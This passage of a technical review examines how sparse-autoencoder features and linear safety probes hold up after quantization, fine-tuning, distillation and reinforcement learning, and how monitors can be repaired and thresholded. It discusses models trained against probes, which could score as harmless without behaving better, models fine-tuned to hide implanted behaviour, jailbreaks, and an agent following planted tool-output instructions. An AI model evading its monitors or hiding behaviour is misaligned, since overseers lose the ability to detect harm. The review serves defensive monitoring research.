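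The dictionary's training text may explain the missing part of the refusal direction better than the checkpoint does. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained dictionaries on the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, using either web text or conversations. The dictionary trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with web text.

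In dictionaries trained on the chat model's activations, a single feature learned from conversations approximated the refusal direction about as well as 32 features learned from web text. The web-text dictionary had a feature for mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb", but apparently no clean one for a harmful request that the model is about to refuse. Such requests are rare on the web, so a dictionary with about 32,000 features is unlikely to include one for them. Retraining a dictionary on the latest checkpoint may therefore not help much if the text stays the same. These results come from one very small model, with one dictionary per combination of checkpoint and text.

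### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

Comparing dictionaries trained separately on each checkpoint is an unreliable way to find new features, because dictionaries differ even when they are trained on the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that, for one feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, dictionaries that differed only in their random seed shared 30% of their features.

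A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. It takes a pair of activations for the same text and encodes them as a single set of feature strengths $f_j$. Each feature then has two directions, one for each model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}.$$

If a crosscoder feature matters only in the chat model, its direction for the base model should shrink to zero. Early work with crosscoders found many such features and took them for concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

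Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of them were artefacts. To keep the number of active features low, the original crosscoder adds a penalty for each one:

$$f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

A crosscoder can make a shared concept look specific to one model in two ways. First, if the concept is weaker in the base model, setting its base direction to zero may reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error, so the concept looks new. Second, the penalty adds the lengths of the two models' directions, so it is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones, one for each model. Training therefore doesn't favour a single shared feature over two duplicates, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features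 with identical directions.

To detect these cases, they took each chat-only feature and calculated how strongly it would have to be present in the base model to explain that model's activations best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2.$$

Dividing this by the same quantity for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed a version of this test.

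Their fix, called BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed total number of active features across each batch of text. Two separate features use up two places in that total where a shared one would use one, so training favours the shared feature. Most of the features that this crosscoder labelled as chat-only passed the test.

Several kinds of features remained specific to the chat model after the correction. Some respond to different grounds for refusal, such as a request for dangerous instructions or a stereotype about a nationality. Others respond when the user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings or specifies how long the answer should be. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

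Minder and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's later layers. Over the second to tenth tokens of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the less specific half closed 6%. Replacing only the activations at the turn markers closed about as much of the gap as adding the more specific half.

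However, all the crosscoder's features together closed only 59% of the gap over full answers, and the part of the activations that it failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the features did. The detailed results also come from one middle layer of a small model, so they don't show whether chat-specific features are more common in late layers.

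These findings don't necessarily contradict feature drift. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. Suppose the base model has a direction for caution, active in medical warnings, and fine-tuning makes it active at the end of harmful requests as well. The base dictionary would show an old feature in a new context, while the crosscoder might show a chat-only feature for harmful requests. Nobody has yet established how many chat-only features are old features active in new contexts.

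### Why a good average can hide a missing feature

Like CKA, these average scores barely register rare features. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens and accounts for a fraction $s$ of the typical variance when it is. Losing it completely raises the FVU by roughly

$$\Delta\text{FVU}\approx p\,s.$$

For a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance there, the increase is 0.00001, which no evaluator would notice. Prediction loss has the same weakness, because a signal that determines refusal on only one request in a thousand hardly changes the average loss on ordinary text. The overlap figures from *SAEPO* can't show that a rare feature has disappeared either, since they cover only the most frequently active features.

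*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) deletes the half of Gemma 3 1B's weights with the smallest values, then applies a public dictionary to the model. The dictionary still explained 92% of the variance, compared with 99% in the intact model, but the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries with some parts left untrained matched fully trained ones on prediction loss, although they explained far less of the variance. A low prediction loss is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features.

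Yeo and colleagues could detect the loss in Gemma only because they could calculate the refusal direction independently, from labelled harmful and harmless requests. A feature known only from the dictionary has no such reference, and it could fade after an update without affecting any of the usual scores.

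## Does a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint still work on a later one?

A linear probe trained on an earlier checkpoint often still works on a later one, but this depends heavily on what the probe detects and how the model has changed. In the largest test so far, storing a model's weights at lower precision rarely harmed its probes, but fine-tuning with LoRA seriously weakened more than 40% of them. Another study found almost no loss after much heavier training. Both studies found little loss on the one set of prompts they shared, so they disagree less than they seem to.

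### A benchmark of twelve updates

Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect four properties of a prompt:

- harmfulness, using prompts that the public dataset WildGuardMix labels as harmful or harmless
- the presence of specific personal data in otherwise similar text
- high stakes, using artificial prompts that vary the stakes but keep the topic
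- refusal-compliance, using the safe and unsafe requests in XSTest

Each probe used the activation after layer 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24, at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt. Duan trained five versions of every probe on different samples of the training data, then applied them unchanged to updated models.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs fewer resources to run. Three were LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, safety data and the removal of personal data from text. Another three merged those adapters permanently into the weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on top of a quantized model. Three of the quantized versions weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and training sample. Duan calls each combination a cell.

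| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
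| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The difference between quantization and fine-tuning makes sense. Quantization rounds each weight to a nearby value and is meant to keep the model's output the same, so it is unlikely to change the activations' direction much. Fine-tuning isn't constrained in this way, so it can change their direction more.

The 720 LoRA cells come from only six adapters, three for each model, and the QLoRA cells come from only two, so the evidence is narrower than the number of cells makes it look. The comparison between them is also uneven, because both QLoRA adapters were trained on safety data, while the LoRA average includes the general and personal-data adapters. Some of the gap between 43% and 54% could therefore come from the training data rather than the quantized starting point.

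In Duan's tests, nearly the same cells failed whether or not the adapter was merged into the model's weights. An unmerged adapter adds its small matrices to the computation every time the model runs, while merging adds them to the weights once, so both versions should behave the same apart from rounding. This shows that the change in the weights causes the damage, whether or not the adapter is merged. The tests don't show what happens to a probe when a developer merges two separately trained models.

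LoRA weakened probes at most of the six depths, and QLoRA did the most damage around the middle layers. Quantization had little effect at any depth. The damage was not concentrated near the output, where fine-tuning usually changes activations most. A frozen probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, so the layer whose activations change most may not be the one where the probe fails.

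### Some properties are much more fragile

Results varied almost as much between the four properties as between the updates. In this table, recall is the share of positive examples that the probe detects when it wrongly flags 1% of negative examples.

| Property | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall | AUC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57% |
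| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 8% |

These figures understate the effect of fine-tuning because they combine all twelve updates, and only 16 of the 768 serious drops came from quantization. Fine-tuning must therefore have caused a serious drop in more than 80% of the personal-data cells but at most 12% of the refusal-compliance cells.

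Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow, detailed property, which the model may represent along low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Some of the adapters also trained the model directly on handling personal data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in a later test the probe's AUC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under all three updates Duan tried.

Part of the contrast comes from the fixed cut-off of 0.05. A probe that starts with an AUC of 0.993 can lose much more of its separation between the classes than one that starts at 0.848 before its AUC drops by that much. Assuming bell curves, as in the earlier worked example, losing a tenth of the separation lowers an AUC of 0.993 by about 0.007 and an AUC of 0.848 by about 0.025. Converted in the same way, Duan's medians correspond to losing roughly 31% of the separation for personal data, 12% for harmfulness, 12% for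 high stakes and 8% for refusal-compliance. Personal data is still by far the most fragile, but the other three are closer together on this measure than in their rates of serious drops.

### How AUC hides missed cases

For harmfulness, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, but the median recall at 1% false positives fell by 0.10, so the probe missed ten more of every hundred harmful prompts. The bell-curve model predicts almost the same drop in recall, from about 48% to 37%, when AUC falls from 0.946 to 0.922. AUC averages over every threshold, including lenient ones that no operator would use, while recall at 1% false positives depends on the highest scores among harmless prompts.

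The contrast is even larger for the high-stakes probe, which lost 0.014 in AUC and 0.117 in recall. The personal-data probe lost less recall than either, but probably because its recall was low to begin with. Under the same model, a probe with an AUC of 0.848 would catch only about 19% of positive examples at that threshold. Individual recall figures are noisy because each test had at most about 150 negative examples, and 1% of those is one or two prompts. The medians over hundreds of cells are more reliable.

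Most of the benchmark tests probes on activations from the prompt. In a smaller check with 12 cells, Duan also tested probes on the model's responses, and these lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompts. A monitor for something that emerges only while the model writes, such as deception, could therefore become outdated faster than the main results suggest, though 12 cells are too few to be sure.

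### Repairing a probe without labels

Duan's refitted probes recovered nearly all of the lost AUC, but refitting requires labelled examples, which can be expensive to collect for a rare kind of behaviour. Duan therefore tested a cheaper repair, called label-free realignment, which works as follows:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the updated model, and store the activations at the probe's layer.
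2. Fit a map that brings each new activation as close as possible to the old activation for the same prompt.
3. When the updated model runs, apply this map to its activations and give the result to the old probe.

Suppose the map multiplies an activation by a matrix $A$ and adds a fixed vector $c$. If $w$ and $b$ are the old probe's weights and offset, and $\phi'_\ell(x)$ is the updated model's activation, the repaired score is

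$$w\cdot\big(A\,\phi'_\ell(x)+c\big)+b=(A^\top w)\cdot\phi'_\ell(x)+(w\cdot c+b).$$

The right-hand side is another linear probe, with weights $A^\top w$ and a new offset. The repair therefore gives new probe weights, as refitting does, but it computes them from the old weights and pairs of activations. It needs no labels because the old weights already contain the information from the original labels.

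Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe hadn't deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all 111 others. The criterion was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70, but most results were much better than that. The personal-data probe returned to an AUC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model, and the harmfulness probe to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the improvement depends on matching each prompt with itself.

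*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a more severe loss in small models, where probes that had worked well fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The same kind of map restored them in all nine cases. A map that could only rotate the activations recovered only about half of what was lost, and full recovery also required some stretching or shearing, in 16 to 64 dimensions. Real changes in activation space are therefore more complicated than the pure rotation in the worked example.

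Realignment has practical limits. The developer must still have the old model to produce the activation pairs. The map is fitted to activations on the chosen prompts, so it will probably be least accurate along directions that hardly vary across them. If a property never appears in the prompts, the realigned probe might detect it poorly, even if the average match is excellent. The benchmark doesn't test this because Duan's four properties are all common enough to fill a dataset.

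Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail before running the updated model, using information such as the property, the layer and the original probe's accuracy. For a family of updates the predictor had never seen, its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the true losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. For an unfamiliar model, the correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.67. The benchmark included just two models, so the predictor had little data on how models differ.

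### Large rotations with little loss

Tsatsos tested a much larger change, from a base model to a finished successor. Each of four base models had two successors, the original developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, using 800,000 examples. Tsatsos trained probes on the base models with XSTest's 450 prompts and always tested them on prompt types left out of training.

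The table shows AUC on the successor for the old probe, applied unchanged, and for a new probe trained on the successor. Rotation is the angle between the two models' safety directions. Each model's safety direction runs from its average safe prompt to its average unsafe one.

| Base model and AUC | Successor | Old probe | New probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.878 | distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
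| | chat | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.908 | distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | chat | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 0.899 | distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| | chat | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 0.931 | distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | chat | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The change in the old probe's AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle. On a second set of prompts from OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse too readily, the change ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

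However, the old probes did worse than new probes on all eight successors, by 0.006 to 0.033. This loss is hard to see when comparing an old probe's scores on the base model and the successor, because the two classes were easier to separate in the successors. On the Qwen2.5-14B chat model, for example, the old probe scored 0.027 higher than on the base model but 0.025 lower than a new probe.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated them by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety. Distillation seems to typically rotate directions in these models by 30 to 35 degrees.

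### Why the probe keeps more than the cosine predicts

For the distilled models, the cosine rule from the earlier worked example predicts that a frozen probe keeps 82–86% of the separation available in the successor, but the probes kept 88–98%.

The prediction fails because the rule wrongly assumes that activations spread equally in every direction around their average. A probe learns to give little weight to coordinates that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to safety, so its weight vector doesn't point directly from one average to the other. The line between the averages can then turn within those coordinates while the probe's scores hardly change.

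Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the second is so noisy that the probe gives it no weight. In the base model, the mean activation for unsafe prompts minus the mean for safe prompts is $(4,2)$. In the successor, this difference is $(4,-0.5)$. The safety direction, which is the direction of this difference, has rotated by 34 degrees, so the cosine rule predicts that 83% of the separation remains. But the probe uses only the first coordinate, where the difference is still 4, so the separation it measures is unchanged.

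Tsatsos considers this explanation consistent with the data but treats the pattern as exploratory because it rests on four distilled models. In the chat models, the old probes retained more of their performance than the cosine predicted in two cases and less in the other two. A rotation can also harm a probe more than the rule predicts if it moves the difference between the classes out of the coordinates the probe uses.

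### What the probe was detecting

A probe can keep working after an update because it detects something simple, such as alarming words. To check this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text of the prompts alone. On XSTest, which uses alarming words in both safe and unsafe requests, the best classifier reached an AUC of 0.728 using short sequences of characters, while the probes reached 0.878–0.931 on the base models. The probes therefore detected more than the wording of these prompts.

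The probes' advantage over the text classifier was much smaller on OR-Bench, where the classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Apparently, the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

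The false alarms became more common after the update. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, even though their AUC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042. This is a serious problem for a monitor that blocks requests.

Changing the prompts affected probe performance more than changing the model did. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. On the same base models, that threshold caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. An operator who sees a probe fail after an update should therefore consider whether users' prompts have changed too.

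### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies mostly agree on XSTest. Duan's refusal-compliance probe, which comes from XSTest, was the most stable of the four and lost a median of 0.005 AUC. Tsatsos trained all its probes on XSTest, so its good results are for a kind of probe that also did well in Duan's benchmark. The OR-Bench test changed the prompts but used the same probes. Tsatsos did not test a probe for personal data, where Duan found the largest losses.

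The probes also used different tokens. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt, while Duan used only the last token of a prompt in chat format. That token comes just before the model's answer, where fine-tuning on new answers probably has a strong effect. Averaging may also smooth out changes that affect a single position. Neither study compared the two methods on the same update, so it is unclear how much the choice of tokens matters.

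Layer choice probably matters less, at least for XSTest. Tsatsos chose the layers where a simple classifier worked best on the training prompts, while Duan used six fixed layers, including some where probes worked poorly. But Tsatsos also tested a simpler probe at every layer of every model, and the largest loss was 0.030.

Duan trained small adapters on chat models, while Tsatsos's successor models had gone through far more training, so the amount of training is a poor guide to how well a probe will keep working. This may be because narrow training can distort a distinction that it never uses, whereas training on many subjects is more likely to preserve it. Testing this would require applying Duan's four probes to Tsatsos's models.

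### From a base model's answers to a chat model's

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied probes that predict a number instead of a category. They asked three base models from the Gemma 2 and Yi families for figures that chat models usually refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. They wanted to predict the models' answers, whether or not those answers were true.

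Each probe was trained on the base model's activations from the sentence "This document describes" followed by the name of the occupation, country or person. It was then applied to the chat version, and its predictions were compared with the answers the chat version gave after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass refusal. For many questions, the base model's probe did about as well as one trained on the chat model. Transfer was best for countries and much less reliable for political figures and invented names. In many of the failures, the chat model's own probe also did badly, so there was little information to transfer.

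Both the activations and the answers can change between the two models, which makes this test harder. But Shrivastava and Holtzman measured success by correlation, which is unaffected by a constant shift or change of scale. A probe that predicted every figure 20 points too high would get the same score as a perfect one.

These results fit with the poor transfer of Llama's refusal direction in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, because that study used the direction to steer the model's behaviour. A probe needs only a difference between the activations for two kinds of input, while steering also needs the later layers to respond to that difference as they did before. A direction can therefore still work for probing after it has stopped working for steering.

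### Probes during reinforcement learning

In a preliminary test, Tsatsos also tried base-model probes on successors trained only with reinforcement learning. The average cosine similarity between old and new activations was at least 0.9998, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. The models had changed so little that this was a weak test of whether probes still work after further training.

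Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found that a probe trained on the base model became clearly less accurate as Olmo-3-7B underwent reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt contained several pairs of names and tasks, then distracting text, then a question about which task belonged to one of the names. The probe identified the right task 86.4% of the time at first, but only 71.4% by the end of the run. The accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint also fell, to 79.2%.

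Refitting therefore recovered only about half of the loss, much less than in Duan's benchmark. The model also became worse at the task, with its accuracy on ten pairs falling from 59% to 51%, so some of the information may have disappeared or become harder to find. It is unclear how much of the loss this explains, because another measurement in the same paper found no clear trend for refitted probes. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that every probe will still work after reinforcement learning just because it changes few weights.

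Training a model against the probe itself threatens the probe's reliability more directly. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), such training pushed a frozen probe's scores for harmful answers below its threshold, although a new probe could still have separated them from harmless ones.

### Probes carried through pretraining

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test within a single pretraining run. It uses probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, without waiting for the model to write the answer. The most successful probe was a small transformer that takes in activations from every layer of the larger model.

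A probe trained on OLMo-3-7B's checkpoint at step 200,000 had an AUC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the final pretraining checkpoint. In Apertus-8B, the AUC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by the last checkpoint, where a newly trained probe scored 0.786. These losses are small given how much training separates the checkpoints.

But these results are weaker evidence about stable directions. A linear probe averaged only 0.581 in the one checkpoint comparison that included it, so Liu and colleagues reported transfer only for more complex probes. Some of the stability could also come from the questions, because hard questions tend to stay hard throughout training. A probe that mostly estimates difficulty would transfer well even if it detected little about the current model. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to one checkpoint's weights, its score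 fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe's estimate fell only from 52% to 46%. This would be expected if the probe relied partly on difficulty.

### Truth probes on models with altered beliefs

An update can also change the property a probe is meant to detect. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained chat models on tens of thousands of invented documents about a fictional company and its AI assistant. The models came to treat the company as real and became more likely to accept unrelated fictions as real. Qwen3-14B's probability that the Tyrell Corporation from the film *Blade Runner* is real rose from 3% to 53%.

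Before this training, Nutter and colleagues fitted truth probes to the models, using simple true and false statements about cities, numbers, translations and general facts. The frozen probes still worked well on such statements after the training. Their average AUC in the altered Qwen models was about 0.98 without chat formatting and about 0.90 with it.

The same probes did much worse at separating real things from fictional and made-up ones. In Qwen, AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65. When Nutter and colleagues trained the update on the base model and then added it to the chat model's weights, AUC fell only to 0.75, and the model's answers also distinguished reality from fiction more clearly. After a further round of supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to hide their new behaviour, AUC rose to 0.91 with either method.

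In Llama-3.3-70B, AUC fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.82, but the gap between the average scores for real and made-up things shrank from 28.6 to 11.1 percentage points. The probe still ranked most of them correctly, but a threshold chosen on the original model may no longer be reliable.

The drop in AUC probably reflects both a change in what the model treats as true and a change in how it represents truth. If a model now treats Tyrell Corporation as real, a truth probe that gives the company a higher score is working as intended. But Qwen's answers and the probe's scores changed differently. Made-up things became more believable in the answers, while the probe's average score for real things fell from 76% to 60%. Refitting the probe on the same simple facts could help separate the two changes, because the answers to those facts should have stayed the same.

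## What should be checked before an old monitor is used on an updated model?

An old probe still returns scores after it has stopped working, so the developer has to test it on the updated model. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because changes in direction, location and mechanism damage a probe in different ways and need different repairs.

### Matching the failure to the change

If only the direction has changed, the old probe misses more cases. Refitting it at the same layer fixes this. Label-free realignment also fixed it in Duan's tests.

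If the updated model computes the answer at a later layer, the old probe reads the residual stream too early. Refitting the probe at the same layer helps little because the residual stream there contains little information about the answer. The developer needs to train a new probe at every layer and use held-out examples to choose between them. A move to an earlier layer does less harm because the residual stream usually carries the result forward to the layer the probe reads.

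A change of mechanism is the hardest to notice, because the usual scores can stay high. Suppose a model refuses requests that it represents as harmful, and a probe reads that representation. After an update, the model might still represent harmfulness as before but base its refusals mainly on whether the user gives a professional reason. The probe would still pass its old test, but it would no longer measure what mainly determines the refusals.

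A causal test can show whether the mechanism behind the model's refusals has changed. The developer removes the probe's direction from the activations of both checkpoints and counts how many refusals disappear, then does the same with a random direction as a control. If the effect was large before the update and is small after it, the mechanism has probably changed. Fresh examples also help, especially prompts where the old cue no longer predicts the updated model's behaviour.

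A probe that flags dangerous requests from users only has to classify the requests correctly, but one meant to predict the model's own conduct, such as deception, depends on the link between the representation it reads and the model's behaviour.

### A harmfulness probe before and after a LoRA update

Suppose a company monitors a chat model with a linear harmfulness probe, then uses LoRA to teach the model a customer-service style. The first step is to run the same labelled test prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and score them with the unchanged probe.

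In Duan's benchmark, harmfulness probes lost a median of 9 points of recall at a 5% false-positive rate, almost as much as the 10 points they lost at 1%. In the repair tests, most of the damage came from safety training, while an adapter trained to remove personal data lowered these probes' AUC by only 0.017. An update meant to make the model safer therefore needs this check as much as any other update.

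The right false-positive rate depends on what happens after an alarm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. In most of their comparisons, they set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. But the probe in their production system sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier that reads the text, and refuses nothing by itself. A company whose probe blocks requests directly should therefore test it at around 0.1% false positives, while 5% may be reasonable for a probe that only passes requests to a second classifier.

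A low rate requires many harmless examples. Suppose the company sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ harmless prompts. If the true false-positive rate at that threshold were above $\alpha$, all $m$ prompts must have missed the top-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of harmless traffic, which happens with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that probability below $\delta$, the company needs

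$$m\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies this standard result to activation monitors. With $\delta=0.05$, it gives the following minimum numbers:

| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The examples must be independent, so ten rewordings of one prompt count roughly as one. These sample sizes are also minimums, because a threshold set at the highest score may catch few harmful requests. By this standard, Duan's tests were too small to certify a 1% threshold for any single probe.

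If the model works as an agent, false alarms also accumulate over a task. A probe with a 5% false-positive rate at each of ten independent steps will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless tasks. Gao shows that a monitor with a good AUC can still fail at its chosen threshold. In one experiment, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool's output that contained planted instructions, and a monitor predicted whether the agent would follow them. The monitor had an AUC of 0.922, but at the threshold chosen for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors, set for 10% false alarms, had actual false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

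Nobody had updated the model in that experiment, so a bad threshold doesn't prove that an update caused the problem. The company should also run fresh prompts from its current users through both checkpoints. If the probe fails on those prompts with the old model too, the prompts are the cause. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give an example from Google's work on detecting requests for cyberattacks. On the same model, a linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts.

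Once the company has these measurements, it can choose a repair:

| Result on the updated model | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Recall holds after resetting the threshold | scores have shifted | keep the probe, use the new threshold |
| Recall falls, but realignment restores it | direction has changed | use the realigned probe |
| Realignment falls short, but refitting works | direction has changed in a way the map missed | use the refitted probe |
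| Refitting works only at another layer | location has changed | move the probe |
| Old prompts give good results and fresh behaviour doesn't | mechanism has changed | collect new labels, build a new monitor |
| Refitting fails at every layer | information is lost or no longer linear | try a non-linear probe or a text classifier |

Suppose recall at 1% false positives falls from 48% to 37%. With 500 harmful prompts, the standard error of each figure is about 2 points, so the fall is probably real. The company can then fit a realignment map on unlabelled prompts and repeat the test on different prompts. If recall returns to about 48%, the probe doesn't need refitting. If it only reaches 41%, the company should refit the probe on its labelled training prompts, first at the old layer and then at every layer.

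A company with dozens of probes may not have time to test them all at once. Duan's method for predicting failures could help it decide which to test first. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, the method found as many as 38 percentage points more of the serious failures than simpler ways of choosing did. It can't replace testing, because a probe with a low predicted risk may still fail.

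### Training a model against its own probes

Monitoring is more demanding when developers use the probe's score as a training signal. Some people argue against ever doing this, because the model may learn to score well on the probe without behaving any better, and its internals may then become useless for monitoring. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026, tests how justified this concern is.

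The researchers started with two models that readily answered harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a Llama 3 8B model whose refusals they had removed. At each step, the model wrote answers, the probes scored its activations, and LoRA training pushed those scores towards the harmless side. A penalty kept the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original. They compared leaving the probes frozen, updating them continuously, and retraining them from scratch after every step.

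With frozen probes, the scores improved but the model stayed harmful. Continuously updating the probes made its answers much less harmful, and retraining them from scratch had a similar effect. The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the finished models. The table gives the best AUC at any layer. For the original models, it was 0.88 for Mistral and 0.89 for Llama.

| Probes during training | Mistral, one linear probe | Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | Llama, one linear probe | Llama, 16 non-linear probes |
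|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Continuously updated | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Probes could still detect harmfulness at most layers under all three schemes, though they did so less well at some later layers when they were retrained from scratch. On three other datasets of harmful and harmless text, tested only with continuous updating, AUC fell by at most 0.06.

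The updated probes' weights turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, which is a strong reason to refit the old probes before any later audit. Part of that angle may come from the fitting, since many different weight vectors can separate the same examples in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A probe may also be an unreliable alarm even when it can read a concept from the model. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one trained model gave a recipe for a "bomb" dessert. A newly fitted probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", although the answer was harmless. The probe still detected a dangerous topic after the model's behavior had changed, so an operator could get false alarms even after refitting.

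The study covers harmfulness and dishonesty in three models with at most 14 billion parameters, trained for no more than 50 steps. Longer training, larger models or concepts that are harder to label could give different results. The main test used 250 examples of each class, too few to certify a threshold at 1% false positives, and choosing the best layer after testing slightly inflates the AUC compared with choosing a layer in advance. The results are good evidence against the claim that training on probes always destroys monitorability, but they don't guarantee that a new probe will work on behaviour unlike the test data.

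### What laboratories document

A probe is built for activations of a particular width, so a new model with a different architecture needs a new probe. After a smaller update, developers can keep the old probe or refit it. Public documents from 2025 and 2026 describe how laboratories build their probes, but a stated rule for retraining them at each release is hard to find.

Anthropic provides the clearest example of a probe matched to its model. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 for their research comparisons. Their production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its probe reads that model's activations, which suggests that Anthropic trained a new one. This single case doesn't establish what the company does after a minor update.

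The research probe read every layer, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. Refitting such a probe does not require searching for the best layer. If the probe is not refitted, a model update might still make it less reliable, because its score depends on directions throughout the network.

The larger classifier behind the probe offers some protection. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the probe and the classifier tend to catch different things, and that the combined system adds only about 1% to the compute used. Since the classifier reads text, a rotation inside the monitored model doesn't affect it directly. It can stop an outdated probe's extra false alarms from reaching users, but it can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe failed to pass on.

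Google's account is similar. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the misuse probes that Google deployed in Gemini. They explain how to choose a probe's architecture and threshold, and how to pick the best of 100 random seeds. A developer would have to reconsider all of these choices for another model, but they don't present doing so as a routine for every release.

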